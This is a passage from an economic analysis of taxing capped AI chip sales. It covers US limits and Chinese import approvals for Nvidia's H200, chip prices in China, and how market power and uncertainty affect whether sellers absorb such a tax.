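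Washington also limits each buyer. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that in March officials were considering a cap of 75,000 chips per Chinese company, counting similar chips from AMD. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that by May about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had permission to buy up to that number each. Later reports put the allowance at up to 100,000 each.

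The main limit is a share of American sales, whereas the cap in the example is a fixed number. Suppose the limit were binding, and permission to sell one more chip in China were worth $40,000 to Nvidia. Each additional H200 sold in the United States would allow Nvidia to sell half a chip more in China, which would be worth $20,000, so Nvidia would have a reason to lower its American price. A tariff on the Chinese sales would reduce that gain, and Nvidia might sell fewer chips in the United States. The tax would then lower the cap itself, as with the European carbon reserve, so Nvidia would also sell fewer chips in China, and the price there could rise.

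### Which limit binds

Chinese companies can't import as many H200s as they want, so the American limits don't determine how many reach China. The Chinese government wants companies to depend less on American technology and use more domestic chips, and every purchase needs separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency.

Hardly any chips arrived for months. In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior American official, told Congress that shipments under the licenses were "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 chips (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, whose data centers don't have enough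 power to run them.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each by then. The story also cites a July report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total.

The American limits are much higher. Ten buyers could import 750,000 chips at 75,000 each, or a million at 100,000 each. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* (2026), a vendor's blog post, gives the only available estimate of the 50 percent limit, about 900,000 chips. Even if all the chips in Hong Kong count toward these limits, the total seems to be below them.

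The location of the unsold chips also says something about which limit binds:

| Limit that binds | Where unsold chips would collect | Who would hold the rent | Who would bear the tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere in particular | Nobody | Chinese buyers |
| US limit on total shipments | Outside China, without a US license | Mostly Nvidia | Mostly Nvidia |
| Beijing's import approvals | Just outside the mainland, ready to ship | Approved importers and Nvidia, depending on bargaining | The same companies, in shares that depend on bargaining |

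The first row assumes that Nvidia could sell every H200 elsewhere, tariff-free, at the same pre-tax price. It would then have no reason to accept less from a Chinese buyer, so the buyer would have to pay the tariff on top.

The evidence fits the third row. Chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval while mainland companies wanted more of them. The American cap, which is the one that comes with a tax, therefore looks slack.

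Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On November 17, Colette Kress said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* noted that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The tariff will raise no new money from these chips as long as the halt lasts.

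### What Chinese chip prices show

If Beijing's import controls bind, H200s should cost much more on the mainland than Nvidia charges for them, and their price should depend on how many get in. The price of a server with eight H200s rose from 2.1 to 2.2 million yuan in late 2025 to between 4.8 and 5 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Spot "Cleared by the Hour"* (2026). It reached about 5.75 million in mid-September. By the end of October a seller was asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, CNA reports.

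The tariff can't explain most of this increase. Even if customs valued the whole server at its late 2025 price in China, the tariff would be around $80,000, while the price rose by almost $600,000. The price had also more than doubled before the first sizable licensed deliveries in August, and until then hardly any of the H200s on the mainland could have been subject to the tariff.

In June, some Chinese traders told reporters that Beijing's controls on H200 imports had made the shortage much worse, according to World Journal's *Nvidia AI晶片在中國黑市價格翻倍*. But they also described American, Taiwanese and Malaysian crackdowns on smuggling, which had reduced supplies and made the trade riskier for middlemen. Part of the high price therefore pays middlemen for taking that risk.

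Nvidia's newer B300 is a useful comparison because the United States bans its sale to China altogether. In June a B300 server sold for about $1.1 million on the Chinese black market and $400,000 in the United States. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by late November sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. That ratio implies an American price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000.

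The American price rose by around half in five months, while the Chinese price roughly tripled. The American rise reflects the worldwide shortage, and the widening gap between the two prices reflects the barriers between the countries. If the H200 followed a similar pattern, the shortage would explain some, but not most, of the increase in its Chinese price. The American ban acts as a binding cap of zero on the B300, so smugglers collect whatever rent is left after their costs and risks, and Washington receives no tariff on those chips.

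Most of the H200 figures are asking prices, and actual sale prices may have been lower. In October a Chinese university bought two H200 cards for 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026). A server quote of 6 million yuan works out to 750,000 yuan per chip. The two prices are hard to compare because the server includes other expensive parts and the university may have had an older price. Shanghai Metals Market found that many sellers would sell no fewer than 32 servers at a time, while most buyers wanted fewer than ten. A small buyer in a hurry may have paid well over the usual price.

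These prices are weak evidence of how Nvidia and its Chinese customers divided the tariff. Suppose a company with Beijing's approval pays Nvidia $40,000 for a chip worth $100,000 on the mainland. If Nvidia adds a $10,000 tariff to the invoice, the company's gain falls from $60,000 to $50,000. If Nvidia pays the tariff itself, its profit falls by $10,000 instead. Either way, the same number of chips enters the country, so anyone buying on the unofficial market still pays $100,000.

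To work out how Nvidia and its buyers split the tariff, we would need to know the price Nvidia charged. The company did not say how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200 or how many chips it sold. Nvidia may have little bargaining power over the stock in Hong Kong. If those chips have already passed through an American laboratory, someone has paid the tariff and can't get it back. If that was Nvidia, it gains nothing by refusing a buyer who won't cover the tariff, unless it can get a better price elsewhere.

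If Beijing let Chinese companies import freely, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would enter the mainland and the price there would fall. If the companies then wanted more H200s than Washington allows, the American limit would bind and most of the tariff would come out of Nvidia's profit. If they wanted fewer, perhaps because they preferred newer Chinese chips, neither government's limit would bind and they would pay the tariff themselves.

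## Sellers with market power

Nvidia sells so many chips that it can raise the price by selling fewer, and a tax reduces the profit it gives up on each lost sale. When the cap is binding, Nvidia will still absorb a moderate tax, but it will start to cut output before the tax reaches the full gap between price and marginal cost.

### How much tax a monopolist absorbs

If one company makes all the chips in the example, it sells them for $50,000 each at the cap of 4 million. The last chip brings in $50,000 but lowers the price of every chip by half a cent, which reduces revenue by $20,000 over 4 million chips. The company's marginal revenue, the amount that sale adds to its total revenue, is therefore $30,000. After the $10,000 production cost, the chip adds $20,000 to profit, so the shadow value of the cap to a monopolist is $20,000, half of what it was for small sellers.

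To put this as a rule, let K be the cap, P(K) the price at which buyers want exactly K chips, and s the amount by which each additional chip lowers the price. With a marginal cost of c and a tax of t, the last chip adds this much to the monopolist's profit:

P(K) − s × K − c − t

The first two terms are marginal revenue. In the example, marginal revenue falls as output grows, so every earlier chip adds more to profit than the last one does. If the last chip is worth making, they all are. Output therefore stays at the cap, and the price at P(K), as long as

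tax ≤ marginal revenue at the cap − marginal cost

A small seller ignores the term s × K because nearly all of the fall in price hurts other companies. Its limit is therefore the whole gap between price and marginal cost, which is $40,000, compared with $20,000 for the monopolist.

| Tax per chip | Chips made | Buyers' price | Treasury receives | Monopolist's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
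| None | 4 million | $50,000 | nothing | $160 billion | $40 billion |
| $20,000 | 4 million | $50,000 | $80 billion | $80 billion | $40 billion |
| $25,000 | 3.5 million | $52,500 | $87.5 billion | $61 billion | $31 billion |
| $30,000 | 3 million | $55,000 | $90 billion | $45 billion | $22.5 billion |

The $25,000 tax from earlier examples is slightly more than a monopolist would absorb in full. The company cuts output below the quota until marginal revenue covers both the tax and the production cost, and buyers pay a tenth of the tax. Each dollar of tax above the amount the company would fully absorb raises the price by 50 cents.

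A treasury might still set the tax above the limit, because a tax of $30,000 raises $10 billion a year more than a tax of $20,000. The increase costs buyers $17.5 billion a year and the monopolist $35 billion.

### Several large sellers

Economists often describe competition among a few large companies with the Cournot model, in which each company chooses its output given what the others make. Suppose two equal companies may each make 2 million chips. The last chip each sells still lowers the price by half a cent, but the company loses that half cent on only 2 million chips, or $10,000. Its marginal revenue is $40,000, so the two companies absorb any tax up to $30,000. With more companies, the largest tax they absorb approaches $40,000.

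| Equal companies | Output without a cap or tax | Largest tax absorbed, cap of 4 million | Largest tax absorbed, cap of 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 million | $20,000 | none |
| 2 | 8 million | $30,000 | none |
| 4 | 9.6 million | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 | 10.9 million | $38,000 | $16,000 |
| Very many | 12 million | $40,000 | $20,000 |

A cap of 8 million chips does not constrain a monopolist that makes only 6 million and charges $40,000 for each. A tax of $10,000 per chip leads it to make 5 million and charge $45,000. Under the same cap, price-taking sellers would make all 8 million chips, sell them for $30,000 each and absorb the tax. Without the tax, the monopolist charges $30,000 more per chip than it costs to make, even though the cap does not limit its output.

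If companies differ in size, the largest one starts cutting output at the lowest tax. A company with rights to 3 million of the 4 million chips would start cutting once the tax passed $25,000. A rival with the other million would be willing to pay a tax of up to $35,000, but it couldn't replace the missing chips because it would already be using all its rights. A regulator could discourage such cuts by reassigning unused rights to other producers, since the large company would then lose sales without raising the price.

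Okumura (2012) proves in *Volume and Share Quotas in Oligopoly* that for any set of company quotas, some set of excise taxes would lead Cournot competitors to make the same quantities without the quotas. If the example had no cap, a tax of $20,000 would reduce a monopolist's output to 4 million, and a tax of $30,000 would do the same for two equal companies. These taxes are the limits in the table. With the cap in place, any smaller tax leaves output unchanged.

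This equivalence can fail if companies have fixed costs. In Okumura's example, demand is P = 15 − Q, and each of two companies has a fixed cost of 14 and no cost per unit. One has a quota too large to matter and makes 6 units, while the other makes its full quota of 3. The price is 6, and the smaller company earns 4 after its fixed cost. A tax of 3 per unit on that company is just within its marginal-revenue limit, but it would turn the profit into a loss of 5 and drive the company out of the market. The remaining company would then make 7.5 units and charge 7.5. A tax on chips could likewise raise the price by driving out a smaller designer, even if every designer that stayed would have absorbed the tax.

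Market power also makes the price of a quota right a less reliable guide for setting the tax. Suppose the tax is $25,000 and two equal companies trade rights with each other. A trade doesn't change total output, so a right is worth the full $15,000 that a chip earns after tax and production costs. But the government could add only $5,000 to the tax, not the full $15,000, before both companies began to cut output.

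### Excise and ad valorem taxes

A monopolist has less reason to cut output under an ad valorem tax than under an excise tax of a fixed amount per chip. With output capped at 4 million chips, it keeps making every permitted chip until the ad valorem tax reaches two thirds of the price, which is about $33,300 on a $50,000 chip. With the fixed tax, it does so only until the tax reaches $20,000 per chip.

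The difference comes from what happens when the monopolist makes one fewer chip. It loses a $50,000 sale but gains $20,000 from the higher price of its other chips, so its revenue falls by $30,000. Under an excise tax of $20,000 per chip, it saves the tax and the $10,000 production cost, which together offset the lost revenue. Under an ad valorem tax of two thirds, the treasury takes two thirds of the $20,000 gain but also bears two thirds of the $50,000 loss. The monopolist's after-tax revenue therefore falls by only $10,000, which equals the production cost it saves.

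The ad valorem limit follows from the same calculation as before. If v is the tax rate, the last chip adds (1 − v) × marginal revenue − c to profit, so the monopolist makes it as long as

v ≤ 1 − marginal cost / marginal revenue

With a marginal cost of $10,000 and a marginal revenue of $30,000, the highest rate is two thirds. For two equal companies it is 75 percent, or $37,500 a chip. Price-taking sellers absorb up to 80 percent, or $40,000, the same as their limit for an excise tax. Adachi and Fabinger (2018), in *Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition*, note that the two taxes are equivalent under perfect competition, and they give a condition that covers both taxes at any degree of competition. Applied to a binding cap, it becomes

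(c + t) / (1 − v) ≤ P − θ × (P − monopolist's marginal revenue)

where θ is an index of market power: zero for price takers, one half for two equal Cournot companies and one for a monopolist. In the example, the right-hand side is 50 − 20θ. Setting either tax to zero gives the limits for the other.

At its limit, the ad valorem tax on a monopolist raises $133 billion a year, compared with $80 billion for the excise tax. It also leaves the government little incentive to exceed that limit, because a slightly higher rate would raise less than $0.1 billion more.

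But a tax that takes two thirds of any price increase also takes two thirds of the reward for making a better chip, as the earlier research example showed for a rate of 50 percent. An ad valorem tax is also harder to enforce, because Nvidia sells chips together with servers, networking equipment and software, and could set a low price on the chip and a high one on the rest. Officials collecting an excise tax need only an accurate count of the chips. An ad valorem tax is better if the government mainly worries that a dominant seller will cut output, but the case for it weakens if the government also wants better chips.

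### Why purchase rights can be worthless

In the earlier example of purchase rights, competing sellers charged $10,000 per chip and each right was worth $40,000. With 4 million rights in circulation, a monopolist can sell 4 million chips at any price up to $50,000, so it charges $50,000 and the rights become worthless.

In trade theory, the buyers are importers with licenses and the monopolist is a foreign supplier. *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas* points out that the quota's implicit tariff is then zero, even though an actual tariff would be needed to reduce imports by the same amount. In the chip example, that tariff would be $20,000.

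The invoice price stays at $50,000 under a tax of up to $20,000, and the monopolist bears the whole tax. Cloud companies that received their purchase rights for free lose nothing, because the rights were already worthless. If the sellers competed, the cloud companies would bear the whole tax. Auctioning purchase rights to a monopolist's customers would raise nothing, but a tax of $20,000 would raise $80 billion from the monopolist.

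In the 1980s, several economists proposed that the United States auction its import quotas. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that auctions in five industries, including steel and textiles, could have raised $3.7 billion in 1987. Another estimate for the same industries was $5.15 billion. Both assumed perfect competition, and Krishna (1989) argued in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* that they might be far too high. She credits Shibata (1968) and Takacs with the basic point that a monopolist can raise its price until a license is worth nothing.

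In Krishna's main model, the government sets the quota, the monopolist then sets its price, and the price of licenses adjusts last. Importers compete with each other, and everyone knows what demand will be. Krishna also considers a monopolist that has customers in other countries and must charge the same price everywhere, because buyers could otherwise resell the good. Raising the price to capture the value of the licenses then reduces its sales elsewhere, so one might expect it to raise the price less.

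The prospect of losing sales elsewhere keeps a monopolist from raising its price until import licenses are worthless, but only if the quota is tight. When the quota is near the original import level, a small price increase barely reduces its profit elsewhere, because it was already charging the most profitable price. Suppose the demand elasticity is 3 and the importing country has as many buyers as the rest of the world. Krishna's formula then implies that licenses stay worthless until the quota cuts imports to an eighth of their original level. If the country had only a tenth as many buyers as the rest of the world, a cut of about 14 percent would give licenses value. A worldwide limit on chip purchases would leave no unrestricted customers to lose, so licenses would be worthless however tight the limit was.

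Uncertainty can also give rights a value. Suppose the chip monopolist has to set its price before it knows whether demand will be P = 70 − 5Q or P = 90 − 5Q, which are equally likely. Its best price is still $50,000. If demand is low, the rights are worthless, but if it is high, they are worth $20,000 each. Buyers who don't mind risk would pay $10,000 for a right in advance. Krishna accepts that real license auctions would raise some money for this reason.

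If the monopolist can change its price more often than the license market adjusts, it takes the license price as given. Licenses then have value under any binding quota, provided importers believe they can always buy another at the current price. If importers understand that the number of licenses is limited, many license prices are possible, including zero unless the quota is quite tight.

Licenses also have value if the monopolist is a domestic company outside the quota and the foreign suppliers compete with one another and sell substitutes for its product. The quota lets the domestic company raise its price, so more buyers turn to imports and compete for licenses.

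A companion paper by Krishna (1988), also called *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues*, finds that rivalry among foreign suppliers eases the problem only gradually as their number grows. Rivalry helps because a supplier that raises its price loses customers to the others. Suppose the demand elasticity for the whole product group is 2 and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between brands, is 4. With two suppliers, her formula implies that a quota must cut imports by 44 percent before licenses are worth anything. With four suppliers the figure is 13 percent, and with ten it is 4 percent.

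*Making Altruism Pay in Auction Quotas* (Krishna 1990) finds that giving producers part of the license revenue reduces their incentive to raise prices, so licenses regain some value. When a foreign monopolist charges one price everywhere, sharing the revenue can even leave everyone better off than under free trade. Sharing wouldn't work in the chip example, which has only one market. If the monopolist received half the revenue from purchase rights, raising its price by a dollar would still bring in another dollar per chip and lose it only 50 cents of that revenue.

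Beijing's approvals for importing Nvidia's H200 resemble purchase rights. A monopolist free to set its price would charge approved companies close to the mainland price, so the approvals would be worth little. Nvidia probably can't charge that much, because Beijing can refuse the chips and steer buyers to Chinese ones.

### How a quota can help rivals raise prices

A quota can also change how companies compete. *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices* (Krishna, 1985) studies agreements like those that limited Japanese car exports to the United States. A facilitating practice is an arrangement that helps rivals keep prices high without conspiring.

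In one model, a home company and a foreign company sell similar products and compete on price. Normally, a company that raises its price loses customers to its rival. But if a quota holds the foreign company to its current sales, it can't serve any more customers, so the home company can raise its price without losing as many buyers. The foreign company can charge more too.

In Krishna's numerical example, each company initially charges 5, sells 7.5 units and earns 37.5. A quota limiting the foreign company to the 7.5 units it already sells then raises both companies' prices. By her formulas, the foreign company charges about 5.65. The home company sometimes charges 7, which makes the quota bind, and sometimes about 5.22, which doesn't. It earns about 40.8 on average either way, and the foreign company's expected profit also rises.

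A tariff does not have this effect, because a company that pays it can still take its rival's customers. In the model, if the quota is not too strict, the foreign company prefers it even to a tariff that leads to the same level of imports and whose revenue the government returns to the company.

If chip companies compete on price, capping each one at its current output might raise prices, even though the cap would not require any company to produce less. In the Cournot model, where companies compete on quantity, the same cap changes nothing. Krishna notes that a limit on market share can have a similar anticompetitive effect when companies compete on quantity.

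This argument matters less under a cap as tight as 4 million chips, because the price is already the highest at which sellers can sell their full quota. The greater danger is that rivals start to act like a single company. Two equal companies would each absorb a tax of $25,000, but if they acted together, they would cut output to 3.5 million and raise the price to $52,500. A regulator that published each company's monthly output might help them coordinate, because each could check that the other was limiting output.

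### How concentrated chip supply is in 2026

Estimates of Nvidia's market share vary with the measure used. Nvidia has supplied 70 to 90 percent of AI chips during the boom, according to Marketplace's *Nvidia’s leadership shakeup could cost the company’s chip dominance* (2026), though its share has slipped over the past year or so. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at about three fifths of AI computing power.

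In the example, a company with 60 percent of a cap of 4 million chips would absorb a tax of up to $28,000 per chip, while one with 90 percent would absorb at most $22,000. A tax of $25,000 would leave the price unchanged only if the largest seller had no more than 75 percent of the cap.

The shares are uncertain. *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, covers five large designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For most of its figures, the high end of the likely range is about twice the low end. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and the least in those for Amazon. It measures computing power by the chips' technical specifications, so a cap that counted chips would produce different shares.

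AMD, Nvidia's oldest competitor, is still small by comparison. Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in* reported in August that AMD's data center revenue had more than doubled to $6.7 billion in a recent quarter. Nvidia's total revenue for the July quarter was $96.2 billion, according to Mint's *Google, Amazon, OpenAI are making AI chips*.

The more serious competition comes from Nvidia's customers. Amazon's chief executive said in July that its chip business would bring in more than $25 billion a year if it were a separate company. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of chips it designed itself. OpenAI has introduced its own processor, and Google and Amazon have begun selling chips to other companies.

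Making chips for its own use doesn't give a company the same reason to cut output. A higher chip price doesn't benefit a company that sells no chips, and it hurts one that also buys from Nvidia. The formula for the limit uses the number of chips a company sells to others minus the number it buys. Google might still want to limit its computing power to keep cloud prices high, but that would depend on competition among cloud companies.

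Customers' own chips have not yet stopped Nvidia from raising prices. In August, some of its largest customers learned that servers with Nvidia chips would cost over 15 percent more in many cases, according to people who spoke to Mint. Amazon's cloud division plans to buy 2 million more Nvidia processors over the next two years, although it has its own chips. The price increase may partly reflect the rising cost of memory, so it doesn't show how much market power Nvidia has, but customers with good alternatives would have been more likely to refuse it.

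Nvidia's buyers are also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue in the quarter ending in October, Tom's Hardware reports. Sales to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses grew 195 percent over the year, compared with 71 percent for sales to the largest cloud companies.

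Nvidia's list of direct customers is a poor guide to buyers' bargaining power. Three direct customers provided 14, 11 and 11 percent of its revenue in the October quarter, but Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) notes that a direct customer may be a server builder that supplies several cloud companies. The same may be true of the single direct customer that, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, made up 22 percent of sales in fiscal 2026.

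Individual bargaining could raise the amount of tax a large seller absorbs. The monopolist in the example cuts output because one more sale lowers the price of all its chips. If it negotiates a separate price and quantity with each cloud company, it can sell one an extra chip without lowering the price for the others. Its marginal revenue is then close to what the last chip is worth to its buyer, so the limit rises toward $40,000. Some of the tax may still fall on the cloud companies, because the tax shrinks the gain that the two sides divide.

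A legal cap on output could weaken the cloud companies' bargaining position. Their strongest threat is to make their own chips, and they would need quota rights to do so. If the regulator handed out rights in proportion to past output, it would protect Nvidia's current share. Reserving more rights for Google, Amazon and AMD could make sellers more likely to absorb a tax.

Adachi and Fabinger's analysis leaves out a further complication, market power at several stages of production. Suppose a single foundry sells to a single designer, each sets its own price, and making a chip costs $10,000 in total. The designer adds its markup to a foundry price that already includes one, so they make only 3 million chips even without a cap. The cap of 4 million would then not bind, so any tax would raise the price. Large companies usually avoid this double markup by agreeing on quantities as well as prices.

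Nvidia doesn't seem to be holding back output now. A company trying to keep chips scarce would have little reason to make purchase commitments as large as Nvidia's, although large orders can also keep memory away from rivals. If Nvidia wants to sell more chips than it can get made, its marginal revenue is probably above its marginal cost. A cap below current production would then bind despite Nvidia's market power, and Nvidia would absorb the tax, at least if it were small.

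Nvidia's gross margin alone doesn't show how large that tax could be. In the example, the price is $50,000 and the marginal cost is $10,000 whether there is one seller or a thousand, so the margin is 80 percent either way. To find the limit for a large seller, a government would also need to know how far the price falls when the company sells more chips, which company accounts don't show.

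## Taxes set above the rent

In the example, sellers who take the price as given absorb a tax of up to $40,000 per chip, twice as much as a monopolist would. Suppose the government sets the tax at $50,000. At the old price of $50,000, the tax would equal the seller's entire revenue, and the seller would lose the $10,000 it cost to make each chip. Sellers therefore cut output until the price reaches $60,000. Buyers want only 2 million chips at that price, half of what the cap allows.

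The cap is now slack, and the tax alone determines output. Each further dollar of tax raises the price by a dollar. For price-taking sellers with equal costs, one rule covers taxes on both sides of the limit:

buyers' price = P(K) or c + t, whichever is larger

| Tax per chip | Chips made | Buyers' price | Sellers keep per chip | Treasury receives | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 4 million | $50,000 | $10,000 | $120 billion | $40 billion |
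| $40,000 | 4 million | $50,000 | nothing | $160 billion | $40 billion |
| $50,000 | 2 million | $60,000 | nothing | $100 billion | $10 billion |

Compared with no tax, sellers lose $40,000 on each chip they still make, and buyers pay the other $10,000 of the tax.

Setting the tax too high does more damage than setting it too low. A tax of $30,000 leaves $40 billion a year uncollected, but producers keep that money. A tax of $50,000 costs the treasury $60 billion and buyers $30 billion compared with a tax of $40,000, and producers gain nothing. Together, these losses equal the $90 billion in lost value from 2 million chips that nobody makes. A government that is unsure of the rent and does not want fewer chips should therefore err toward a lower tax.

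With a cap of 4 million chips, even a treasury that cared only about revenue would not set the tax above $40,000. With a looser cap, it might set the tax above the rent. If the cap were 8 million, the rent would be $20,000, and a tax equal to the rent would bring in $160 billion. A tax of $30,000 would bring in $180 billion, though it would cut output to 6 million and raise the price from $30,000 to $40,000.

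Fankhauser and colleagues describe the same problem in carbon markets. If a new carbon tax is higher than the existing permit price, demand for permits is likely to fall to zero, and the tax in effect replaces the permit system. The tax may cut emissions further, but governments lose what they spent building that system. A chip cap would still have some use as a backstop. If demand grew to P = 90 − 5Q while the tax stayed at $50,000, producers would want to make 6 million chips, and the cap would bind again. Until then, quota rights would be worthless, and their zero price would show that the tax was too high but not by how much.

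### Producers with different costs

Suppose half the quota belongs to companies whose chips cost $10,000 each to make and half to companies whose chips cost $30,000. At a price of $50,000, the first group earns $40,000 a chip before tax and the second $20,000. A tax of $25,000 is below the $30,000 average but above what the second group earns, so at that price the second group would lose $5,000 on each chip.

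The tax is safe only if companies can trade their quota rights, as in the earlier example of high-cost producers. If they can't, the high-cost companies halve their output, total output falls to 3 million, and the price rises to $55,000. The low-cost companies lose only $20,000 a chip because the higher price offsets part of the tax. The largest tax that doesn't raise the price is $20,000, the rent of the highest-cost producer whose chips the market needs.

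If companies can trade quota rights, low-cost companies with enough capacity buy all the other rights, and chip buyers still pay $50,000. Even without a tax, this would save $40 billion a year in production costs. But if the low-cost companies could make only 3 million chips, trading would not help chip buyers. The last million would still have to come from high-cost plants, and the price would again be $55,000 because those plants would shut down rather than sell at a loss.

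Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) points out that a single price automatically screens out high-cost producers, while separate quotas for each company do not. A tax on top of untraded quotas also drives out high-cost production, but the quotas stop low-cost companies from replacing it.

A government could also prevent useful trades by taxing them. In the example, a right is worth $20,000 more to a low-cost company than to a high-cost one, so a charge of $25,000 on each transfer would stop the trade and raise no money. *Rent capture in rights based fisheries* (Grafton, 1992) compares seven ways of charging for tradable fishing quotas when boats differ in their costs. Two of these, the transfer charge and a lump-sum fee, could each distort who fishes and still collect less than the full rent.

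### When demand falls

A fixed tax can also end up above the rent if demand falls. Suppose demand for AI weakens to P = 45 − 5Q. The cap still binds, because producers would make 7 million chips without it, but the 4 million chips it allows now sell for $25,000 each, and the rent is only $15,000 per chip. A tax of $25,000 per chip, which was well below the rent before, now halves output to 2 million and raises the price to $35,000.

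An ad valorem tax of 50 percent would have collected the same $25,000 a chip when the price was $50,000. After the fall in demand, the price is $25,000 and the tax is only $12,500. Sellers keep $12,500, which covers their cost of $10,000, so they still make 4 million chips. Each tax raises $50 billion a year in the weaker market, but the fixed tax leaves buyers $30 billion and producers $10 billion worse off than the ad valorem tax does.

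### Taxes and quotas under uncertainty

Fishelson and Flatters (1975), in *The (non)equivalence of optimal tariffs and quotas under uncertainty*, concluded that tariffs and quotas are not equivalent, even under perfect competition, if supply and demand can shift. Two years later Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, in a competitive economy with uncertain demand, a tariff is better than a quota that raises the same expected revenue. But *A welfare analysis of tariffs and equivalent quotas under demand uncertainty* finds cases in which a quota is better for the importing country even though its government collects none of the rent. The ranking depends partly on how often changes in demand make the quota slack.

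Weitzman's rule is more useful for a chip cap because it can take account of harm. A regulator must choose either a price or a quantity before knowing what the regulated activity will cost. If the regulator knew everything, the two would work equally well. Otherwise, let σ² be the variance of marginal cost, k the slope of the marginal cost curve and b the slope, ignoring its sign, of the marginal benefit curve. Then, approximately,

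advantage of a price over a quantity = σ² × (k − b) / (2k²)

A fixed quantity is better than a fixed price when the marginal benefit curve is steeper than the marginal cost curve. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to provide them may waste money, but offering a price might produce too few flights.

For a chip cap, the "cost" is the value of the chips that people go without, and the "benefit" is the harm avoided. The cost per chip rises by $5,000 with each additional million chips given up, so k is 5. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the four-millionth chip does $40,000 of harm and that harm per chip rises by $15,000 with each additional million chips, so b is 15. Demand is equally likely to be P = 60 − 5Q or P = 80 − 5Q. Without a cap, a $40,000 tax would lead to output of 2 million chips in the first case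 and 6 million in the second. A cap would hold output at 4 million in both. By Weitzman's formula, the cap is better by $20 billion a year. If every chip did the same harm, b would be zero and the tax would be better by $10 billion.

These comparisons are between a tax alone and a quota alone, but a tax on top of a quota acts like a quota when demand is strong and like a tax when demand is weak. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, credits Roberts and Spence (1976) with the insight that a well-chosen combination beats either policy alone.

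In the example, the best combination is a cap of 4.5 million chips and a tax of $32,500 per chip. If demand is strong, the rent is $47,500, so the cap binds and sellers absorb the tax. If demand is weak, the rent at the cap is only $27,500, so the tax cuts output to 3.5 million. In both cases, the last chip is worth exactly its production cost plus the harm it does. A government may therefore deliberately set a tax above the rent if it wants fewer chips sold when buyers value them less. Buyers bear part of such a tax when demand is weak.

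### Taxes that follow the rent

A government that wants only the rent needs a tax that falls when the rent falls. In the original example, the designs below all take $25,000 a chip, except the auction, which takes the full $40,000 if many companies compete. The last two columns show the results if demand weakens to P = 45 − 5Q, and if demand is unchanged but the production cost rises to $30,000.

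| Design | What the government must measure | Weaker demand | Higher production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tax of $25,000 | Number of chips | 2 million at $35,000 | 3 million at $55,000 |
| Ad valorem tax of 50 percent | Sale price | 4 million at $25,000 | 2 million at $60,000 |
| 62.5 percent of the price above $10,000 | Sale price, and a suitable base | 4 million at $25,000 | 1.3 million at $63,300 |
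| 62.5 percent of profit | Sale price and cost | 4 million at $25,000 | 4 million at $50,000 |
| Yearly auction of rights | Who holds how many rights | 4 million at $25,000 | 4 million at $50,000 |

Taxes based on price work well when demand falls but worse than a fixed tax when costs rise. At a price of $50,000 and a cost of $30,000, the rent is $20,000, but both price-based taxes still take $25,000, so sellers lose $5,000 a chip. Because the treasury takes half or more of any price increase, the price has to rise by $10,000 under one tax and $13,300 under the other for sellers to break even. This matters for chips in 2026 because memory has become much more expensive.

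An ad valorem tax can exceed the rent even when costs are stable. In the example, a 50 percent tax takes the whole rent once the price falls to $20,000, and at lower prices it reduces output. Namibia charges its fishing companies quota fees based on the value of the catch. Wiium, an economist at Reykjavik University, found from a 2002 survey that the hake industry's net returns turned negative once these fees were deducted. The fees may have exceeded the rent, although Wiium warns that the cost data need improvement.

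A tax on the price above a base can't exceed the rent as long as the rate is below 100 percent and the base is at least the production cost. If the cost rose to $30,000 and the government raised the base to match, the tax would be $12,500 and output would stay at 4 million. But keeping the base close to the cost is difficult because it requires the same information as a profit tax.

Auctions leave bidders to estimate the rent, and if demand falls after the auction, the winners lose money but still make their chips. The government collects less if there are few serious bidders. Selling rights one year at a time also makes building a plant risky, since its owner can't be sure of having the rights to use it.

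Fankhauser and colleagues recommend a minimum auction price to governments that want to keep carbon prices from falling too low. When demand for chips is weak, a minimum of $25,000 per right would have the same effect as the fixed tax. Companies would buy only 2 million rights, and buyers would pay $35,000 per chip.

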